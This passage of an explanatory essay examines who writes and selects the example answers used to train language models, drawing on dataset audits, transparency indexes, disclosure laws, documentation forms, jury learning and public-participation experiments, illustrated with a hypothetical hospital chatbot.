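Hiring specialists should reduce factual mistakes, but it does not settle questions that qualified doctors disagree on, such as whether to ask the patient first. On these, a curator's written instructions may affect the answers more than the writers' qualifications.

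### Examples that nobody wrote in Hausa

A dataset's description can also mislead readers about who wrote the data. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 21 collections of safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French. They counted each language within a collection separately, for a total of 25 cases, and checked the authors' claims against the methods sections and the released files.

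Two of the Hausa datasets had less local authorship than they appeared to. TukaBench's prompts were written in English, translated by machine, and then corrected by native speakers. Its public release contained 300 Hausa prompts, although the paper describes 986. UbuntuGuard is described as written by experts, but they wrote only the English material from which models generated the policies and conversations.

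UbuntuGuard also provides a fair comparison between Swahili and Hausa, because it used the same process for both. One native speaker per language checked 20 samples. UbuntuGuard required a score of at least 70 on its own measure of translation quality. The Swahili policies scored 93 and the Hausa policies 66, but UbuntuGuard released the Hausa policies anyway. A curator who saw only that the dataset covered ten African languages would not know that the Hausa policies had failed this test.

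Neither African language had any original examples about self-harm or sexual content. Both had some translated examples, but people may refer to these subjects indirectly, in ways a translation from English would miss. In a small test with 14 prompts per language, models refused about 90 per cent of dangerous requests in English and about 40 per cent in Hausa. One author wrote those prompts, and no other native speaker reviewed them.

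Only six of the 25 cases reported how well annotators agreed on labels in the language concerned. The usual measure, kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.75 for one set of Hausa posts but only 0.13 for a set of Kenyan passages that local fact-checkers had classified as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues attribute the low figure to the categories, which were designed to compare countries and may not match distinctions that Kenyans make. Careless annotation could also explain it.

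The audit is limited because only one person assessed each case, though the authors jointly reviewed the cases they had flagged. Many of the datasets are also tests or labelled posts rather than answers for a model to copy. These datasets still matter to a curator because they determine which unsafe answers a filter or an evaluation will catch.

### Another model writes the answers

Developers now get many exemplars by distillation, so choosing a demonstrator often means choosing a teacher model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model, shows that such exemplars can enter training before fine-tuning. After the initial training on web text, the developers trained Olmo on 100 billion tokens of selected material. About 1.1 per cent came from Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, and 1.9 per cent from a set of general reasoning examples. The report labels both as synthetic.

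For Tülu 3, the label is only mostly accurate. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo, published a version for fine-tuning in 2024 and listed how many examples came from each source. Grouping the sources by author gives these approximate shares of its 939,344 examples:

| Who wrote the answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Language models | 76% |
| People, for a project in which fluent speakers wrote in many languages | 11% |
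| People, for two other collections of model answers | 2% |
| Older research datasets converted into questions and answers | 11% |

The people who assembled Tülu 3 chose its sources, but models wrote most of the example answers. Most of those model-written answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. OpenAI's earlier choices of writers and instructions therefore indirectly influence models that other organisations train on Tülu 3. Outsiders can trace this influence only as far as OpenAI, which has not published the exemplars behind GPT-4.

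A developer can also give the teacher a written standard. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. A standard can take effect quickly. Suppose a hospital has a model write 10,000 answers under the instruction to recommend whichever treatment adds the most months of life. Changing the instruction to "ask what the patient wants first" and running the model again could change nearly all the answers in a day. To get the same change from human writers, the hospital would have to persuade or replace them. A written standard is therefore easier to inspect and correct, but one person's wording can also outweigh what many doctors would have written.

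A published standard does not show which teacher the developer used, how well that teacher followed the standard, or which answers the developer discarded. Wan and colleagues found that seven of 13 companies disclosed which other models their main model depended on, including any teacher used for distillation. The six that did not were Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

### Companies describe the behaviour but not the writers

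Wan and colleagues' index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The drop overstates the change in disclosure because 55 of the questions were new, many others were stricter, and the set of companies was different. Only nine questions stayed the same.

Transparency did nevertheless decline. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025, and some stopped disclosing information they had previously published. Meta, for example, no longer disclosed its instructions to the people who created its data. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. The index team prepared reports for six companies from public documents, so these companies had less opportunity to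 disclose anything new.

Twelve of the questions concern how companies acquire data. Three of these are about people who write new data:

- What are the five largest sources of this data?
- What instructions did the writers receive?
- How much are the writers paid, where do they live, and what protections do they have?

Two more questions are about the purpose and main sources of model-written data, and the remaining seven cover matters such as web crawling and licences. The table compares the results with those for four questions about how the model should behave, including which behaviours it must avoid and what standing instructions it receives.

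| Company | Total (of 100) | Acquiring data (of 12) | Model behaviour (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 3 |

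Companies often disclose what they want their models to do, but not who provided the demonstrations. On average, they answered 67 per cent of the behaviour questions adequately, but only 31 per cent of those about acquiring data. Anthropic answered every behaviour question but only a quarter of the data questions. OpenAI's single point means it answered at most one of the five questions about human and model authors.

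Companies give reasons for this secrecy. Anthropic described 27 of the 100 items as proprietary. Google warned that details about training data could help attackers plant harmful text where developers would collect it. This is a reasonable argument against publishing a list of websites, but it hardly applies to writers' pay or instructions. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage disclosure. Disclosure is evidently possible, since IBM answered all 12 data questions, but IBM sells mainly to businesses and may gain more from openness than a company with a popular chatbot.

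A perfect score would show where the main human-written data came from and what the writers were told. Answers to three further questions about data processing would show how the data was filtered. But the index does not cover how a company screened its writers, how often they disagreed, or whose answers it rejected. In the hiring test example, the company could answer every question without revealing that the test had excluded most of the doctors who would ask the patient first.

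### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties for breaking it have been possible since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation searched exhaustively for public summaries of training content but had found only five by 12 January 2026. They assess whether each summary is clear and detailed, and whether people could use it to exercise the rights it is meant to protect, especially over copyright and personal data. The summaries are therefore more useful for finding out whether a newspaper's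 articles were used than for finding out whose judgement a chatbot imitates.

The template sorts training content by source, such as public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data. It includes a question about which models generated the synthetic data, so a summary may identify a teacher model, but no question about who wrote the human answers or what instructions they followed. Its questions about processing cover copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but not how the developer judged quality.

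California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data or labels they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned or modified them. The developer must also state whether it used synthetic data, but need not name the model that produced it. A sufficiently detailed description of the cleaning could reveal a quality filter. Like the European template, the law does not require developers to disclose who wrote the answers or how they chose the writers.

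Suppose a company trains a medical chatbot on 10,000 answers licensed from a data supplier and 50,000 written by a model. In Europe, it would have to describe the licensed data and identify the model that wrote the other answers. In California, it would have to name the supplier or other source and disclose that it used synthetic data. A patient could read both disclosures without learning whether doctors or students wrote the 10,000 licensed answers, or whether they were told to recommend whatever adds the most months of life.

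## How could the choice of exemplars be made answerable?

Even if the patient could find out who wrote the chatbot's answers, the company could still refuse to explain why it chose those writers. Accountability here means that the curator records the choice and gives reasons for it, outsiders can test its effects, and the people affected can contest it. Researchers have proposed tools for each of these, though mostly for datasets of labels and ratings rather than written answers.

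### Forms for describing a dataset

Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known form of record in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A datasheet answers seven groups of questions, on a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The curator should read all the questions before collecting anything, while the plan can still change, and answer each group at the matching stage of the work. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) quotes datasheet questions, including who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who helped collect it.

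Curators tend to leave out the information readers most need to judge a choice of exemplars, such as who the demonstrators were and whose answers the curators removed. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that documentation for public datasets is most complete on how to use the data and least complete on how the creators collected and processed it.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes documentation for language datasets that gives more detail about the people involved. A full data statement includes the curator's reasons for choosing the texts, and the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position of their writers and labellers. It also covers whoever wrote the labelling guidelines, and may cover the curators. If the dataset reuses older ones, their statements go in an appendix. When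 a fact is unavailable, Bender and Friedman want the statement to say so.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) focuses on paid online workers. It provides a form for documenting how the curator framed the task, selected the workers, chose a platform, analysed the results and released the data. Platforms usually treat workers as interchangeable and select them by quality scores. Díaz and colleagues argue that this hides how workers' own experience influences their judgements.

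None of these forms was designed for a dataset that other models wrote. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposed documenting a model's ancestry as a graph. Each node is a website, dataset, benchmark, model or online AI service. Each arrow means that one of these influenced another, and has one of 13 labels, such as generating data, filtering data or evaluating answers. Hong and colleagues drew maps by hand for 15 model families and recorded 2,778 dependencies. Olmo 3's map has 681 nodes and GPT-4's has 38, mainly because OpenAI disclosed much less.

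The maps revealed demonstrators the developers had not meant to use. Olmo 3's developers avoided direct use of Meta's Llama models because of the models' licence. But they trained Olmo 3 on a dataset that reused questions Llama 3.1 had rewritten for an earlier mathematics dataset. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements by Claude 3, whose outputs Anthropic had accidentally collected from the web.

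A record can also cover the examples a curator rejected. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built CuratorKIT, a program that attaches a log to every example. Each processing step adds an entry that later steps cannot change, and the program saves every rejected example with the reason. Records of rejected examples would fill a gap in the transparency index, which does not cover whose answers a company rejected.

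### A record for the hospital

A short record for a fine-tuning set could combine all these elements. Suppose the hospital that runs a medical chatbot hired its writers through a test of agreement with its own researchers. Its record might read:

> The hospital compiled these 60,000 answers in spring 2026 to fine-tune a chatbot for patients choosing a treatment. Two surgeons and a data manager wrote the instructions and chose the writers. Of the 200 doctors who applied, 120 said treatment should aim for the longest life and 80 said they would first ask what the patient wants. The hospital hired the 134 who agreed with the surgeons on at least 16 of 20 test questions. Of these, 115 came from the first group and 19 from the second. They wrote 10,000 answers, about 75 each, following their own judgement, and about 1,400 of these answers first ask what the patient wants. A language model wrote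 the other 50,000, instructed to recommend whichever treatment adds the most months of life. The appendix names the model and its known sources. Reviewers rejected another 600 answers, and the log gives the reason for each. Every answer has the same weight in training. The hospital did not ask about the writers' ethnicity or religion. Patients and writers can challenge any answer at the address below, and the hospital will reply with reasons within 30 days.

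A reader can work out from this paragraph that doctors who ask first made up 40 per cent of the applicants, but their approach appears in only 14 per cent of the doctors' answers and about 2 per cent of the whole set.

The record also puts the writers' privacy at risk. If the hospital divided its 19 ask-first doctors by gender and four age bands, the eight groups would average two or three people each, and colleagues could probably guess who they were. Bender and Friedman recommend giving ranges instead of exact values, and asking people's permission to collect and publish their details. The hospital could also publish only totals and keep the individual details for an auditor. Either way, the public learns less about the writers, which seems reasonable when the groups are so small.

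### Twelve seats and two verdicts

Even a complete record may not include the reasons for a choice. Hong and colleagues looked for justifications in the passages that documented their 2,778 dependencies and found them for 1,014, or 37 per cent. The most common justifications were that a source added diversity or improved quality. Citing quality explains little unless the curator also says who judged it.

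Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a method that forces the curator to make that choice openly. They built it for classifiers that detect toxic comments, where people often disagree and the usual practice is to train on the majority's label. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect ratings together with some information about each person who gave them.
2. Train a model to predict how each of those people would rate a new comment. The model uses the text, the groups the person belongs to, and the person's own past ratings.
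3. Have the curator fill the seats of a jury, usually 12, by describing who should sit in each.
4. Draw 100 juries that fit the description, average the predicted ratings within each one, and take the median of the 100 averages.

If $p_k$ is the number of seats for group $k$ and $s_k$ is the group's predicted rating, a jury's average is

$$v = \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k s_k.$$

The same method could decide which answers become exemplars. Suppose one of the hospital's candidate answers recommends an operation without asking the patient anything. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model predicts a rating of 3 from doctors who favour the longest life and 0.5 from doctors who ask first. The hospital keeps answers that average more than 2.

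If the jury's seats match the proportions of doctors the hospital hired, the first group gets ten seats and the second gets two. The jury's average is $(10 \times 3 + 2 \times 0.5)/12 = 2.58$, so the answer is kept. If the seats instead match the proportions of doctors who applied, the split is seven to five, the average drops to $(7 \times 3 + 5 \times 0.5)/12 = 1.96$, and the answer is removed.

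Gordon and colleagues also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. If the seats are split ten to two, moving two of them gives an average of 2.17, which is not enough to reverse the decision, so three must move. The hospital could publish the number of seats with each decision so that patients could see how much it depended on the choice of jurors.

The curator also has to justify the voting rule. If each juror voted to keep or reject the answer, the second jury would keep it by seven votes to five. Averaging reverses the result because the five dislike the answer more strongly than the seven like it, but that comparison assumes both groups use the scale the same way.

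### What the moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues trained their jury learning system on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people. Its predictions of individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. The standard classifier was less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65.

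They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. Compared with the people who had rated the original data, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Thirteen moderators mentioned diversity or fairness as a reason for their choices, and ten prioritised groups targeted in the sample comments.

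On average, the juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions. Two random raters disagreed about the reversed comments 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the rest. Some of the reversals may come from a better model and not from a different jury. When Gordon and colleagues kept the original raters and predicted their average rating, jury learning had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

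The method also doesn't prevent a curator from filling the jury with people who share the curator's views, or from blaming the jury for an unpopular decision. Gordon and colleagues say the organisation remains responsible, and want it to publish the composition of its juries. They compare the debate this would allow to a Batson challenge, in which one side in an American court case objects that the other removed a juror for a forbidden reason.

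### Should skill outrank representation?

Many doctors would object to filling jury seats by group at all, because a patient with a tumour needs the advice of the best oncologists, and a representative jury could outvote them on survival rates. The objection is sound for questions like that, but skill alone does not settle whether to ask the patient first.

The line between skill and experience is also less clear than the objection implies. Díaz and colleagues describe a project that labelled Twitter images to detect signs of violence among gang-involved young people in Chicago. Social work graduate students had trained for the task, yet their labels differed significantly from those of people with ties to the community, who knew the local slang. In another case, medical experts were more likely than non-experts to mark a text as stating a medical fact when it did not, because they already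 knew the fact was true.

Jury learning can draw on both specialists' and patients' knowledge by changing the jury with the question. A hospital might give all 12 seats to specialists for questions about a drug's side effects, and reserve half for patients for questions about what the treatment is for. Someone then has to decide which kind of question each one is, and give reasons for that decision too.

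If some seats are meant to represent different values, demographic groups are a poor way to assign them. In Gordon and colleagues' tests, a version given only people's group memberships had an error of 0.81, much closer to the standard classifier's 0.90 than to the full system's 0.61. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) grouped raters by the values that seemed to explain their judgements, and found these groups far more predictive than the same number of demographic groups. The hospital would do better to reserve seats for doctors who ask first than for doctors of a certain age.

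### What an auditor could test

The hospital might be sincere about its reasons and still be wrong about the effects. The most direct check is to change the mixture, retrain the chatbot and compare the results, as researchers have done with survey answers from Democrats and Republicans. An auditor might train four versions on different mixtures of the hospital's data. The table shows how often each version should ask first if it reproduces the proportions in its data.

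| Training data | Answers that ask first |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 2% |
| Doctors' answers reweighted to match the applicants | 7% |
| Model-written answers removed | 14% |
| Both changes | 40% |

If the real results looked like this, the hiring test would matter less than the instruction to the language model, because the model wrote five sixths of the answers. The auditor would still need to run the test, since trained models often exaggerate or understate the proportions in their data.

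Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran something close to such an audit in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, with raters in place of writers. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to questions about gender, then used preference optimisation to train separate models on equal amounts of data from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings improved 3.4 percentage points more on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 points more than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings improved 4.7 points more than those trained on Black raters'.

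GPT-4o mini scored the results, so "improved" means that GPT-4o mini gave higher scores. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, but the experts' standard can be questioned too. A fair auditor would report that the groups produced different models and leave others to decide which is better.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than using only the majority's rating. This supports keeping minority ratings, but the full set had about three times as many ratings, which may explain part of the gain.

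Each kind of test needs a different level of access:

- Anyone who can use the chatbot can ask it questions, but this reveals only what it does, not which examples are responsible.
- Tracing an answer back to particular examples, for instance with influence functions, requires the model's parameters and the training data.
- Retraining requires the data, a label showing who wrote each example, the starting model, the training code and enough computing power for several runs.

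Few outsiders have more than the first. Hong and colleagues mention methods for inferring a model's ancestors from its outputs, but these give only probable answers. They also expect developers to refuse fuller access by claiming that their sources are trade secrets. A developer may well have a legitimate interest in keeping 60,000 expensive answers from competitors, but that justifies making access confidential, not refusing it. An auditor could examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a table like the one above. The public would have to trust the auditor, who should therefore not depend on the developer for future work.

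### Asking 1,500 people to rate answers

Audits are useful to people who already suspect a problem. The people affected by a choice of exemplars also need a say in it if they are to contest it. The largest experiments so far have asked them for ratings or principles.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant described their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave, then held up to six conversations with language models, some about values or controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, participants rated answers from up to four of 21 models. The published data links every rating to the participant's pseudonym and detailed profile, so anyone can reweight the participants.

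The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, 100 White participants chose models that satisfied the population slightly better on average than those chosen by 100 representative participants, but left non-White people worse off. A curator who reported only the average would have concluded that excluding non-White raters was an improvement.

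No choice satisfied everyone. American participants preferred the most popular model only 45 per cent of the time when it was among the four on offer. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM profiles to study fine-tuning for individual users. Personalisation avoids choosing one model for everyone, but it still needs limits.

PRISM has limits as a model of public participation. All participants spoke English and worked through an online platform, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues describe the participation as "thin" because people who provide feedback rarely share in the profits. They add that participation works only if developers listen.

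### Asking 1,002 people to write principles

In one case, Anthropic trained a model on principles the public had asked for. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers and Anthropic wrote the principles with 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers then removed duplicates and unsuitable suggestions, leaving 275 statements.

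To keep a majority from imposing its views, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. They then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the shares that agreed with it in each group $g$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Statements had to score at least 0.723 to enter the constitution. The table applies this rule to an imaginary vote in which 60 per cent of participants favour the longest life and 40 per cent favour asking first.

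| Statement | First group agrees | Second group agrees | All participants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the treatment that adds the most months | 95% | 20% | 65% | 0.19 |
| Ask first what the patient wants | 40% | 95% | 62% | 0.38 |
| Explain the risks of each treatment | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |

Most participants support all three statements, but only the third passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection doesn't quite fit this example, because 40 per cent of the participants can block a principle that the other 60 per cent want. But the minority can't get its own principle adopted either, and the contested question goes back to the developer. Smaller minorities have less protection. If 5 participants in 100 reject a statement that all the others accept, and the sorting places all 5 in a group of 40, the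 score is 0.875 and the statement passes.

The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. In this method, a model chooses between two answers according to a principle, and these choices guide further training. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

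The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and disability was among the categories with larger improvements. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and human raters found them about equally helpful. One model did slightly better on harm, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, but it is unclear which, because the paper labels the scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

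Perhaps surprisingly, the public's model matched Americans' political opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than Anthropic's did, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. Participants may want a chatbot to behave differently from themselves, so similarity to the public's opinions is a poor test of whether a developer listened to them.

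Getting a different model also doesn't prove that the training followed the principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and according to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

### Principles, ratings and authorship

Neither experiment let the public choose demonstrators. PRISM's participants could only rate answers that existing models had written. If none of the four answers had asked the patient first, participants could not have rated that approach highly. Participants in the constitutional experiment could have proposed asking first as a principle, but a model would then have applied it to model-written answers. Both constitutional models used the same human feedback on helpfulness, and the public had no say in who supplied it.

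Writing the example answers gives more influence over the details than setting the principles does. "Respect the patient's wishes" could mean asking one question before recommending an operation, or spending most of the conversation finding out what the patient fears. Two doctors who agree on the principle may write very different answers, and a model trained on those answers copies them. But someone who has never treated a patient can judge a principle and still be unable to write a safe answer about drug doses. Patients could therefore help to set the instructions, choose the writers and review a sample of the answers, while doctors do the writing.

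A right to contest would also need a procedure. Suppose a patient finds that the chatbot recommends operations without asking, and uses the hospital's record to trace this to the instruction given to the language model. The hospital could set up a panel that includes patients to hear the complaint, order a test with a different instruction, and publish its decision. The panel would need the power to change the training data, because a hospital that only collects comments can ignore them.

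The writers also need a way to object. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 per cent of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, often because of unclear instructions. Some platforms let clients keep and use work they reject, and clients can block workers who complain. From a log like CuratorKIT's, a doctor could learn that the hospital rejected an answer because it asked a question instead of recommending a treatment. The doctor would still need someone to appeal to, as would any patient who wanted to be asked that question.
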